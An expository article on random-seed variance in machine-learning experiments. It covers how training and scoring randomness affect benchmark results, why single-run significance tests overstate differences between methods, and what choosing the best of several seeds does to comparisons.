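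Few teams can afford to repeat a pretraining run, so Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheaper measure of noise. They pretrained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten that differed in initial weights and ten that differed in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across these runs also varied more between the last few checkpoints (saved copies) of a single run, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. A team with one run can therefore use its checkpoints to see which benchmarks are noisy. The spread between checkpoints is only a rough guide to the spread between seeds, because the correlation doesn't prove that the two are equally large.

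Results for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are more varied. In the visual-reasoning paper, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with three seeds for each of two methods had standard deviations of about 0.3 points in its average score on 14 benchmarks. In *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), the same kind of training gave standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems and 1.0 to 1.4 points on a set of 30. The spread also depends on the training method. Three ordinary fine-tuning runs in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) scored 52.2%, 52.2% and 52.0%, while four runs of a more elaborate method on the same test ranged from 66.5% to 69.9%. On one task in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), three runs of the new method ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%, while the runs of each of two standard methods differed by at most 1.6 points.

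*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used LoRA to teach a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy hardly changed, so the team blamed the training data for several weeks and built five more data sets. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a fixed test of 1,000 items. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. In one follow-up experiment, training on 15,607 examples chosen for the quality of their reasoning gave 69.5%, and training on the same number chosen at random gave 69.0%.

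Other properties of the Greek model varied much less. All three runs reasoned in Greek, and their median reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. The researchers could not tell whether this design makes accuracy more sensitive to the seed, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

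### Randomness in the scoring

Some scoring procedures are random, so a model's score can change without retraining. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) scored nine language models 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls how they sample their answers. On a competition with 30 problems, accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points. Wang measured this same prediction noise. Averaging over more answers from the same trained model reduces it, but does not reduce the variation that comes from training seeds.

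Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calculated how far apart two scores must be before randomness in the scoring is unlikely to explain the gap. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features that researchers can try to interpret, with only a few active at once. Nobody knows the correct features, so researchers rely on indirect benchmarks. Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same autoencoder with different seeds and calculated s, the standard deviation of the five scores.

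The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Because s comes from only five runs, the 95% cut-off is 2.78, from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96. The smallest reliable gap is therefore 2.78 × √2 × s, or about 3.93s. The table gives this gap for five of the metrics, all scored on a scale where 1 is 100%.

| Metric | Average score | s | Smallest reliable gap |
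|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes (classifying text from five features) | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing (classifying text from one feature) | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause (changing one fact by editing features) | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR (removing a bias by deleting 500 features) | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP (disrupting one class by deleting 50 features) | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

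On the last metric, the smallest reliable gap is almost as large as the average score. These thresholds are also too low for comparing training methods, because Chanin did not retrain the autoencoder for them. In a separate experiment, he trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants with any confidence. On nine of the 34, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

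### Failed runs and the trouble with three seeds

The spread across seeds is often lopsided, because a run can fail completely but can beat the average by only a little. Many of Dodge and colleagues' runs on the smaller data sets did no better than always giving the most common answer. The RTE scores therefore had two peaks, one for successful runs and one for failures. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a similar model, RoBERTa, and measured standard deviations from 0.07 points on a task with a large training set to 18.2 points on RTE, where the average accuracy was 69.6%. RTE has only two possible answers, so a spread that wide suggests that some of the five runs were only guessing.

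Whether a run fails can depend on the training settings as well as the seed. Jordan cites work by Mosbach and colleagues which suggests that BERT becomes more stable if the learning rate rises gradually at the start and training lasts longer at a smaller rate. Bad data can also make a method fail on some seeds. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained the language model Llama-2 on data with 40% of the labels wrong. One seed did as well as with clean data, one did 11% worse and one collapsed.

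A few bad runs can account for most of the standard deviation. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) lists the scores of individual seeds for a classifier that flags unsafe prompts. Eight of the first ten LoRA runs scored between 82.96% and 84.59%, and the other two scored 80.74% and 77.71%. The standard deviation of all ten is 2.1 points, but without the two low runs it would be 0.6. Seeds 42 to 44 give 3.3 points and seeds 45 to 47 give 0.85, so two researchers who each ran three seeds could report standard deviations that differ by a factor of about four. With full fine-tuning, where all the weights can change, 15 seeds scored between 83.90% and 85.17%.

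Even without failures, three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chi-squared distribution gives a confidence interval for the true standard deviation. The table shows this interval for a measured standard deviation of 0.5 points.

| Runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 to 3.14 |
| 5 | 0.30 to 1.44 |
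| 10 | 0.34 to 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.40 to 0.67 |

The Greek model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Under Chanin's formula, with the cut-off for three runs instead of five, two single runs of the Greek recipe would have to differ by about 27 points for the difference to count as significant.

These intervals are too optimistic when some runs fail, because the scores are then far from normal. If 10% of a method's runs fail, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The Greek researchers suggested that roughly one run in three scores about 8 points low, but they based this on one low run out of three, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

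One failed run can greatly distort a comparison. With the LoRA run that scored 0.0% included among the eight seeds, the average gap between the two methods was 15.2 points, with a 95% interval across seeds from −11.1 to 41.4. Using the rerun's 75.6% instead would have cut the gap to about 5.7 points. The failure was visible during training, since the loss rose above that of the other seeds from step 50. A researcher could reasonably stop and restart such runs, but the restart rule would then be part of the training method and would have to apply equally to the competing methods.

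## How reliable is a comparison that trained each method once?

Suppose a researcher trains each of two methods once and runs McNemar's test on the two classifiers. If the methods are equally good, the test should find a significant difference 5% of the time. With the seed variance of the shared example, it finds one 17% of the time on 2,000 test items and 42% of the time on 10,000. In these cases the two classifiers usually do differ in accuracy, but because of their seeds rather than their methods.

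### Two levels of chance

The measured accuracy of a run is the sum of three parts:

measured accuracy = method average + seed effect + sampling error

The seed effect is this run's true accuracy minus the method's average over all seeds. Its standard deviation, s, is 0.5 points in the example. Knopov and Shvai (2026) use a model of this form in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* and point out its main consequence, that a larger test set shrinks only the sampling error.

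With one run per method, the measured accuracy gap is the sum of the differences between the methods' average accuracies, their seed effects and their sampling errors. The seed effects are independent, each with variance s², so they add 2s² to the variance of the gap. The sampling errors add d/n, where d is the share of discordant items and n is the number of test items. McNemar's standard error is √(d/n), which omits the variance from seeds.

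Adding test items can't average out a seed's effect, because the same effect applies to the whole test set. The logic problems in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Changing one seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Its results on the other two classes did not change. More problems of the same kind would have measured this drop more precisely but not reduced it.

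*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares agents on simulated maps, divides the variation more finely. Some maps are harder for every agent, but this cancels in a paired comparison. Some seeds do better on particular maps than other seeds do, and the same trained agent can get a different result when it replays a map. The variance that each seed contributes to a paired difference is then

V = σ²(seed) + σ²(seed × map)/M + σ²(noise)/(M × R)

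where M is the number of maps and R is the number of replays of each. The first term has no divisor, so neither more maps nor more replays will reduce it.

### How often identical methods look different

McNemar's z is the measured gap divided by √(d/n). If two methods are identical, the gap has a mean of zero and a variance of 2s² + d/n. Dividing this by d/n gives the variance of z, which is 1 + 2s²n/d instead of the 1 that the test assumes. The test reports a difference when z is beyond 1.96 in either direction, so

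false-positive rate = 2 × Φ(−1.96 / √(1 + 2s²n/d))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In the example, 2s²n/d is 2 × 0.005² × 2,000 / 0.10, which is exactly 1. The standard deviation of z is therefore √2, or 1.41, and the threshold of 1.96 is only 1.39 standard deviations from zero. The false-positive rate is 17%. Half of these false positives favour each method, so a researcher who reports only wins for a new method would make a false claim 8% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

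The table gives the rate for other seed variances and test sets, with 10% disagreement throughout.

| Standard deviation of true accuracy across seeds | 500 items | 2,000 items | 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 5% | 5% | 7% | 26% |
| 0.25 points | 6% | 8% | 19% | 59% |
| 0.5 points | 8% | 17% | 42% | 78% |
| 1 point | 17% | 38% | 67% | 89% |

A significance test finds a difference between two runs of the same method more often as the test set grows. Two runs almost never have exactly the same true accuracy, and a larger test set makes small differences easier to detect. With enough items, the significance test would nearly always find a difference.

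A larger test set also doesn't make a significant result more reliable when the methods differ only slightly. Suppose method B is better than method A by half a point on average. With 2,000 items, the test significantly favours B in 19% of experiments and A in 3%. With 10,000 items, it favours B in 44% and A in 7%. In both cases, about one significant result in seven favours the worse method. When the half-point gap was between two fixed classifiers, only about 3.5% of the significant results on 2,000 items favoured the worse one.

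If the methods have different seed variances, the sum of those variances replaces 2s². Comparing two methods with equal average accuracy and seed standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 points would give a false-positive rate of 42% on 2,000 items. The rate also rises if runs disagree less often while s stays the same. Reducing disagreement from 10% to 5% would raise the 17% in the example to 26%.

The formula assumes that seed effects follow a normal distribution, which is wrong for methods that sometimes fail completely. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on 2,000 examples to detect made-up answers. Most runs had a balanced accuracy of about 97%, but about one in five fell below the required score, several of them to near chance. If a run fails with probability 0.2, exactly one of two runs fails 32% of the time. If the failed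 run scores near chance, a paired test will be significant even on a small test set, and a reader who sees only those two scores will conclude that one method is far better.

Giving both methods the same seed is unlikely to remove the problem, because the same random numbers can have unrelated effects on two training procedures. Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training an image model, each with seeds 42 and 123. The correlation between the two methods' scores on individual test images was 0.878 when the seeds matched and 0.876 when they did not.

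### Adding seed variance to the example

For the claim that A is a better trained model than B, the standard error was 0.71 points and z was 2.83. For the claim that A's training method is better, the standard error is √(2 × 0.005² + 0.10/2,000), or 1.00 points, and z falls to 2.0. The p-value rises from 0.005 to 0.046, which is below 0.05 only because the calculation treats s as known.

A researcher with one run per method can't estimate s from the experiment, and an estimate from elsewhere may be poor. If the figure of 0.5 points came from three earlier runs, the 95% interval for s would run from 0.26 to 3.14 points, and z could be anywhere from 2.5 down to 0.4.

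Seed variance also limits what a single-run comparison can show, because even with an infinite test set the standard error of the gap would be √2 × s. A gap smaller than 1.96 times that, or about 2.8 × s, can't show a significant difference between the methods. In the example, the limit is 1.39 points. A gap several times larger is much safer evidence if neither run failed, so a single run of each method can be enough to detect a very large improvement.

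### Why the two-proportion test seems safer

The two-proportion test's false-positive rate of about 3% in the example is not a good reason to prefer it, because the rate results from two errors that roughly cancel. Ignoring the classifiers' shared mistakes makes the standard error too large, and ignoring seed variance makes it too small. The resulting standard error is 1.10 points, while the actual standard deviation of the gap between single runs of identical methods is 1.00 points, so the test is slightly too cautious.

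The sizes of the two errors depend on the experiment, and on 2,000 items they cancel exactly only when s is 0.59 points. If s were 1 point, the false-positive rate would be 17%. If s stayed at 0.5 points but the test set had 10,000 items, the rate would be 21%, because the test's extra caution shrinks as the test set grows but the seed variance doesn't. Researchers therefore can't rely on the two-proportion test to allow for seeds unless they know s, in which case they can put it in the formula directly.

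### Experiments with identical methods

In 2018, Reimers and Gurevych used their 100,000 runs per task to compare a method with itself. The method was a BiLSTM-CRF, a recurrent network then common for labelling words in text, and the seven tasks included finding names and events. For each task, they split the runs evenly between two supposedly different approaches and compared 50,000 pairs with a paired bootstrap test at the 0.05 level. A correct procedure for comparing methods would have found a significant difference in about 5% of pairs.

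| Task | F1 gap needed for significance (points) | 95% of gaps were below (points) | Significant pairs | Rate predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events, TempEval 3 | 1.19 | 1.48 | 10.7% | 12% |
| Phrases, CoNLL 2000 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 18.4% | 19% |
| German names, GermEval 2014 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 26.8% | 29% |
| Entities, ACE 2005 | 0.65 | 1.21 | 29.0% | 29% |
| English names, CoNLL 2003 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 31.0% | 32% |
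| German names, CoNLL 2003 | 0.78 | 1.61 | 33.2% | 34% |
| Events, ACE 2005 | 1.97 | 4.32 | 34.5% | 37% |

The last column comes from the formula above. The gap needed for significance is about 1.96 times the test's standard error, and the gap that 95% of pairs stayed below is about 1.96 times the actual standard deviation. The ratio of the second gap to the first therefore estimates √(1 + 2s²n/d), even if s, n and d are unknown. The predictions are all within three points of the observed rates, so the normal approximation works well here. The ratios also imply that seed effects added nearly four times as much variance as sampling error on the ACE events task, but only about half as much as sampling error on TempEval.

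Reimers and Gurevych got similar results with another test, approximate randomisation. Tests that work properly should give such results, because many of these pairs of trained models differ in true accuracy.

Their experiment used small networks that few people would use today, but newer collections of repeated runs show the same range. Knopov and Shvai analysed 1,000 runs of a small image classifier and 25 copies of BERT from the MultiBERTs collection. They report each collection's average accuracy p, the standard deviation of its test scores, and the correlation ρ between two runs' results on individual items. Two runs with the same accuracy disagree on a share 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the items, which is enough to calculate how often McNemar's test would find a difference between two runs.

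| Collection | Test items | Average accuracy | Standard deviation of test scores (points) | ρ | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 48.7% | 1.36 | 0.57 | 64% |
| BERT, RTE | 277 | 62.8% | 6.09 | 0.39 | 47% |
| BERT, MNLI | 9,815 | 84.3% | 0.21 | 0.66 | 5% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 872 | 92.0% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 4% |

The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because a few very poor runs produce much of the standard deviation. A single-run comparison can apparently be reliable on MNLI and SST-2. Their test scores varied by about as much as luck on individual items would produce, so the copies' true accuracies were probably almost identical. MNLI's large test set, with nearly 10,000 items, did not cause extra false positives because there was hardly any seed effect to detect. RTE has only 277 items, but its runs varied so much that nearly half of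 the comparisons would be false positives.

Wang made the same kind of check by comparing pairs of training seeds on language-model benchmarks. More pairs differed significantly on Natural Questions than chance would produce if the models were equally accurate, and fewer than that did on HellaSwag, a commonsense test.

Sometimes the random seed decides whether a method seems to work. *Phantom Gains* (2026) studied methods for improving a language model without outside help. A majority-voting method changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three different seeds. Scoring all three runs on the same 175 problems still showed one gain and two losses, so the choice of problems was not the cause. A researcher with one run could have reported either a gain or a loss. Another method, STaR, gained 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points, so any one of those runs would have led to much the same conclusion.

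#### Null comparisons without retraining

The seed in an experiment doesn't always control training. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) ran the same AI agents repeatedly with different evaluation seeds and compared the runs using the exact McNemar test. It found a significant difference in 3 of 52 pairs (6%), which is close to the target false positive rate, as expected when the runs don't differ in training. But some pairs share a run, so the count can't prove that the test is well calibrated.

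Chen, Ovsjanikov and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Steps, Better Plans*, got less reassuring results. They studied models that help a robot navigate by predicting what its camera would see along each of 120 possible routes. Each evaluation seed draws new routes and new random noise for the predictions, but the model's weights stay the same. From three seeds, they built 243 comparisons in which the true difference was zero and counted how many were significant at the 0.05 level.

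- When they evaluated one configuration with two seeds, 3 of 90 comparisons were significant.
- When they measured the effect of the number of prediction steps with one seed, and subtracted the same effect measured with another, 7 of 81 were significant.
- When they did the same for the difference between two models, 11 of 72 were significant, and 9 of these were among the 24 comparisons on a single dataset, SACSoN.

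The 243 comparisons reuse the same three seeds, so the counts are only a rough guide, but 9 out of 24 is far more than the one or so that a valid test would produce. Even without retraining, the standard error from the 500 test items was too small for the differences between models on that dataset. Chen and colleagues responded by averaging over three evaluation seeds wherever they could. Retraining their baseline model with a second seed changed its error by up to 0.09 units, while the three models they compared differed by at most 0.03 in the main tests. They accept that gaps this small are within seed variation.

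### When one run is enough

McNemar's test is valid without adjustment for choosing between two finished classifiers, such as those for the blood-cell instrument, provided nobody chose or tuned them on the test items. For this choice, it doesn't matter if one classifier is more accurate because of a lucky seed.

Wang defends the item-based test on similar grounds, arguing that variance across training seeds is an intuitive standard but "does not correspond to the statistical standard." A seed can make training fail completely, which produces a very significant result, and Wang sees no paradox in this because the two models do differ. The spread across seeds also leaves out data noise, the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

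This is a good argument against using seed variance as the only measure of noise, but it doesn't justify using an item-based test to compare methods. Wang's own analysis helps explain why. A language model can answer each question with a fresh random seed, so the luck on each question is independent and averages out over many questions. Wang notes that this does not hold for training seeds, because one trained model answers every question. Averaging out training luck in the same way would require training a new model for each test question.

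*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats the training seed as the unit of replication in its experiments, because 200 evaluation questions "do not provide 200 independent training seeds." It compares individual pairs of results with exact McNemar tests, and training conditions with permutation tests on the differences between seeds. In one condition, none of eight runs succeeded, but the 95% interval for the success rate extends to 37%, however many questions each run answered.

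Knopov and Shvai simulated the error of treating a comparison of trained models as a comparison of methods. They used AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random positive item a higher score than a random negative one, and set its standard deviation across seeds to 0.01. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling the 4,000 test items while keeping the trained models fixed. When two methods were equally good, the nominal 95% intervals for their difference contained zero only about 53% of the time. Averaging 12 runs per method instead of two didn't help, because the intervals narrowed as fast as the averages became more accurate. The intervals are valid for comparing the trained models themselves.

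The claim about methods matters to anyone who will run the training again, and Choi and colleagues point out that many organisations do. Fine-tuning services retrain for each customer, companies retrain when new data arrives, and a hospital might train a published setup on its own patients' records. These users train with a new random seed, and they can't tell from a test on the original model how likely theirs is to be worse.

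### How common single-run comparisons are

The 85 articles that Bethard read came from a June 2021 search of the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, for articles containing both "random seed" and "neural network". The site would display only 100 results.

| Use of random seeds | Articles |
|---|---|
| One fixed seed | 24 |
| Several seeds, to compare performance | 24 |
| Several seeds, to build an ensemble of models that vote | 13 |
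| Several seeds, to choose a model | 12 |
| Several seeds, to measure sensitivity to the seed | 12 |

The balance between these uses of random seeds did not clearly improve between 2015 and 2021. Bethard thinks the count of 24 articles with one fixed seed understates how common the practice is, because the search missed every paper that didn't mention random seeds, and most of those probably used only one. The sample was also small and depended on the site's search ranking, so it can't give a precise rate.

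Many medical imaging papers do not even test whether the trained models differ. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference, 126 on classifying images and 221 on segmentation (outlining structures in images). More than 80% claimed that their new method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers reported a significance test.

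Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the probability that each paper's top-ranked method was not really better than the runner-up. They lacked the original predictions, so they used other data to estimate how often two methods are right on the same images. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of classification papers and above 30% in 58%. For papers whose methods outlined structures in the images, the figures were 53% and 25%. These estimates include the uncertainty from the test images but not from the seed, so the risk of a false claim about the methods is probably higher still.

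The median classification paper had 500 test images, and Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that supporting a typical 1-point gain in accuracy would take at least eight times as many. A larger test set would make claims about the trained models more reliable, but not claims about the methods if each was trained only once. With the seed variance and disagreement of the shared example, increasing the test set from 500 to 4,000 images would raise the false-positive rate for identical methods from 8% to 26%.

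Model cards, the documents that describe published models, have the same gap. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues surveyed the cards of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, taking the 100 most downloaded and 200 at random from the next 4,900. In the random group, 73% of the cards included evaluation scores and 56% listed a fixed seed, which was 42 in most cases. Only three cards in that group, or 1.5%, included results from more than one training run, and none in the most downloaded group did. No card in either group included how often training failed.

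Cost is the usual reason for training large models only once. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports single-run results without error bars, and explains that this is common in pretraining because repeating full runs is often prohibitively expensive. This is a reasonable excuse for running once, but it doesn't make the result more informative about the method, and small gains still need other evidence that the seed has little effect.

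*Zuse* (Imam, 2026) describes three models that choose among fixed options in 27 European languages, and states that "Almost all configurations were trained once." Retraining on the same data changed two of the smaller models' results by up to 0.5 points, so Imam treats gaps below 0.5 points on the main test suite as noise. That threshold is probably too low. If a third retraining were like the first two, it would have a one-in-three chance of changing the score by more than either of them did. The paper's largest effects are too big to be this kind of noise, since replacing the underlying language model with a larger one raised accuracy from 75.4% to 85.4%. But on another test set, of 764 items, the largest model was 2.5 points behind a rival whose individual answers were not available, so Imam could use only an unpaired test. The p-value was 0.19, which leaves the comparison unsettled even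 for these two trained models, before allowing for variation between training runs.

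## What happens when the best of a few seeds is chosen on the development set?

Researchers who train a method several times often keep only the run with the highest development accuracy. On average the chosen model is slightly more accurate than an ordinary run, but in the shared example two thirds of its lead on the development set is due to chance. This selection also does little to make comparisons between methods more reliable. When two identical methods are compared using the best of five runs from each, McNemar's test still gives a significant result 15% of the time, compared with 17% when using a single run from each.

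### How far the best run stands out

The highest of several random scores is usually above average, even if all the runs are equally good. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The higher of two scores is their average plus half the size of the difference between them. That difference has a standard deviation of √2, so its average size is √2 × √(2/π) = 2/√π. The better of two runs therefore scores, on average, 1/√π or about 0.56 standard deviations above the method's mean.

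For k runs, the expected maximum is

c = ∫ x × k × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(k − 1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. The formula multiplies the chance that one run scores x by the chance that the other k − 1 score less, and by k because any of the runs could be the best. It gives 0.85 for three runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for 50, so each extra run adds less than the one before.

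To turn these figures into percentage points, a researcher needs the standard deviation of the development scores across runs. In the example, true accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs, and luck on the development items adds to the variation. On 1,000 items, the sampling error of a classifier with 87% accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.06 points, but part of that error is the same for every run. Unusually hard items, for example, lower all the scores together and don't change which run comes first. Only the part of the error that differs between runs can affect the choice. Two runs disagree on 10% of items, so this part has a variance of 0.05/1,000 per run and a standard deviation of 0.71 points.

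Development scores therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.71²), or 0.87 points, across runs. The best of five runs is expected to score 1.16 × 0.87, or 1.01 points, above the method's average. Differences in true accuracy account for a third of the variance (0.25 out of 0.75), so on average a third of any run's lead is real. For the best of five, this is 0.34 points of real improvement and 0.67 points of luck.

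| Runs | Lead on the development set (points) | Real part | Luck | Standard deviation of the chosen run's true accuracy (points) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 15% |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 15% |
| 10 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 14% |
| 50 | 1.95 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.43 | 14% |

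The last two columns show why choosing hardly helps a comparison between methods. If r is the real share of the variance and v is the variance of the highest of k standard normal draws, the true accuracy of the chosen run has a variance of

s² × (1 − r + r × v)

With five runs, v is 0.45. Because r is only a third, the variance falls only from 0.25 to 0.20, and the standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.45 points. Using 0.45 points for s in the single-run formula gives the false-positive rate of 15%. As the number of runs grows, v approaches zero but the 1 − r term stays the same, so the false-positive rate falls only to 13%.

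With a development set of 2,000 items instead of 1,000, the real gain from choosing the best of five runs would rise from 0.34 to 0.41 points, but the false-positive rate would fall only to 14%. If the development set ranked the runs perfectly, the real gain would be 0.58 points and the false-positive rate would still be 10%, because the accuracy of a method's best run varies from one set of five to the next.

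Choosing the best of a few seeds is much more useful when some runs fail completely, which the normal distribution doesn't allow for. Suppose that one run in five fails and that the failure is obvious on the development set. The best of three is then a failed run only if all three fail, which happens 0.8% of the time. When two such methods are compared, the chance that exactly one of them is represented by a failed run drops from 32% with one run each to less than 2% with the best of three. However, a paper that reports only the chosen run's score hides the failures from anyone who wants to retrain the method.

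Choosing among many seeds also brought small gains in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tests probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, here to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss, a weighted average of error rates. Compared with the seed in the middle of the validation ranking, the chosen seed reduced test loss by 0.008 on average across designs, but by only 0.003 for the median design. Choosing a better design mattered more, since the middle seed had a test loss of 0.025 for the best design and 0.064 for a simple linear probe.

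The researchers also found that the seed with the lowest test loss was often much better than the one they had chosen, and suggested that better validation data might close some of the gap. It would probably close some but not all of it, because the seed that does best on the test data is also partly lucky there.

### Which results remain valid

The chosen model's test score is still an unbiased estimate of its true accuracy, provided the test set was not used to choose it. The usual confidence interval for that score is also valid, and so is McNemar's test for comparing the model with another finished classifier. This stops being true if the researcher looks at the test scores and then chooses another run.

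The chosen model's development score tends to overestimate its accuracy on new items, because the researcher picked the model partly for its luck on the development items. In the example, a chosen run with a development accuracy of 88% has an expected accuracy of about 87.3% on new items. The overestimate grows with the number of runs, so a development score is hard to interpret without that number.

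Suppose A and B were each the best of five runs. Their 2-point gap, as evidence about the methods, has a standard error of √(2 × 0.45² + 0.71²), or 0.95 points. This gives a z of 2.10 and a p-value of 0.036, compared with 0.046 if each method had run once. Both p-values treat the seed variance as known. The result is also narrower than "method A is more accurate", because it compares the methods only when someone trains five models with each and keeps the best.

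The comparison is unfair if the two methods had different numbers of runs. If a researcher keeps the best of ten runs of a new method but trains the baseline once, the new method gets a real advantage of 0.44 points even when the two methods are identical. On 2,000 test items, McNemar's test would favour the new method 17% of the time and the baseline 3% of the time. The test set is untouched and McNemar's test is correct about the two models, but the new method's advantage comes from its nine extra runs. The same happens when researchers search over many settings for their own method and copy the baseline's settings from an old paper.

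### Experiments with the best of fifty runs

Reimers and Gurevych tested best-of-k selection with the same 100,000 runs per task they had used for single-run comparisons. They divided the runs into groups of 50, kept the run with the highest development score from each group, and compared the chosen runs in 1,000 pairs. Both runs in a pair again came from the same method, so only about 5% of pairs should have differed significantly.

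| Task | Rank correlation between development and test scores | Significant pairs, single runs | Significant pairs, best of 50 | 95% of development gaps were below (points) | 95% of test gaps were below (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events, TempEval 3 | −0.02 | 10.7% | 9.4% | 0.74 | 1.41 |
| Phrases, CoNLL 2000 | 0.26 | 18.4% | 15.8% | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| German names, GermEval 2014 | 0.33 | 26.8% | 16.7% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
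| English names, CoNLL 2003 | 0.23 | 31.0% | 21.7% | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Entities, ACE 2005 | 0.15 | 29.0% | 24.9% | 0.42 | 1.04 |
| German names, CoNLL 2003 | 0.42 | 33.2% | 25.7% | 0.58 | 1.44 |
| Events, ACE 2005 | 0.24 | 34.5% | 29.1% | 1.29 | 3.73 |

Choosing the best run on the development set lowered the false-positive rate on every task, but never to 5%. The rank correlations help explain why. A correlation of 1 means that the development set ranks the runs exactly as the test set does, and 0 means that it gives no information about the ranking. On TempEval 3 the correlation was about zero, and the drop from 10.7% to 9.4% could be chance with 1,000 pairs. In the shared example, the rank correlation would be about 0.39, near the top of the range that Reimers and Gurevych found, so their development sets mostly predicted the test ranking less well than the one assumed here.

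More runs would not have solved the problem. On the English names task, the share of significant pairs fell as the number of runs per group rose, but it levelled off at 40 to 50 runs and was still 21.1% with 100. This matches the arithmetic, since extra runs can't remove the noise in the development set.

Two chosen runs also look more alike on the development set than they are. On each task, the gap between them on the test set was about two to three times the gap on the development set. The best development scores from groups of 50 runs are all near the top of the range, so they barely differ, while the test scores remain spread out. Reimers and Gurevych give a hypothetical example in which two runs of method A both score 78% on the development set. One has a true accuracy of 80% and gets 81% on the test set, and the other has a true accuracy of 76% and gets 75%. If method B's chosen run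 gets 79% on the test set, A wins or loses depending on which of its two tied runs the researcher submits.

This reasoning proves that a significant difference between chosen runs doesn't imply a better method. Reimers and Gurevych present it as a proof that the procedure cannot compare methods on any task, but it doesn't show how often the procedure misleads, which depends on the seed variance. When a method's runs all have nearly the same true accuracy, as with BERT on the MNLI task, the extra false positives would be negligible.

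Reimers and Gurevych recommend using a development set about the same size as the test set. Researchers often prefer a small one so that they can train on more data, but Reimers and Gurevych argue that this limits what can be concluded from a test score. By the arithmetic above, following their advice helps to find a better model but does little to fix comparisons between methods. They also suggest that participants in shared tasks submit several runs, which addresses the comparison more directly.

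### Is the seed a setting to tune?

Bethard argues that researchers should optimise the seed like any other hyperparameter, because a paper that uses one arbitrary seed underestimates what its architecture can do, just as a paper with an untuned learning rate does. Nobody can predict which seed will work well, so the usual approach is to try several at random and keep the one that scores best on the validation set. When computing resources are limited, Bethard prefers a random search over all hyperparameters, including the seed, to a fixed seed.

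Bethard supports this with 2020 experiments by Dodge and colleagues, in which simpler models with tuned seeds beat the published scores of more complex ones on several GLUE tasks. The choice of seed can therefore matter as much as a new architecture. But the comparison between architectures may have used unequal k, since Dodge and colleagues trained BERT hundreds of times per task and the published scores probably came from far fewer runs.

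Bethard also objects to comparing ordinary runs, because runs that nobody would submit to a leaderboard reveal little about which architecture can produce the best model. Bethard recommends tuning each architecture, including the seed, and then using bootstrap samples of the test set to compare the best models. Bethard considers varying only the seed too narrow for comparing whole families of models, and accepts it only when there is nothing else to vary.

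Reimers and Gurevych argue that the chosen run depends on chance and so can't represent its method. Another group of 50 runs would have produced a different best run, with a different true accuracy, and the bootstrap on the test set doesn't account for this variation. It measures the uncertainty about the best models found, which may not be the best the architectures can produce.

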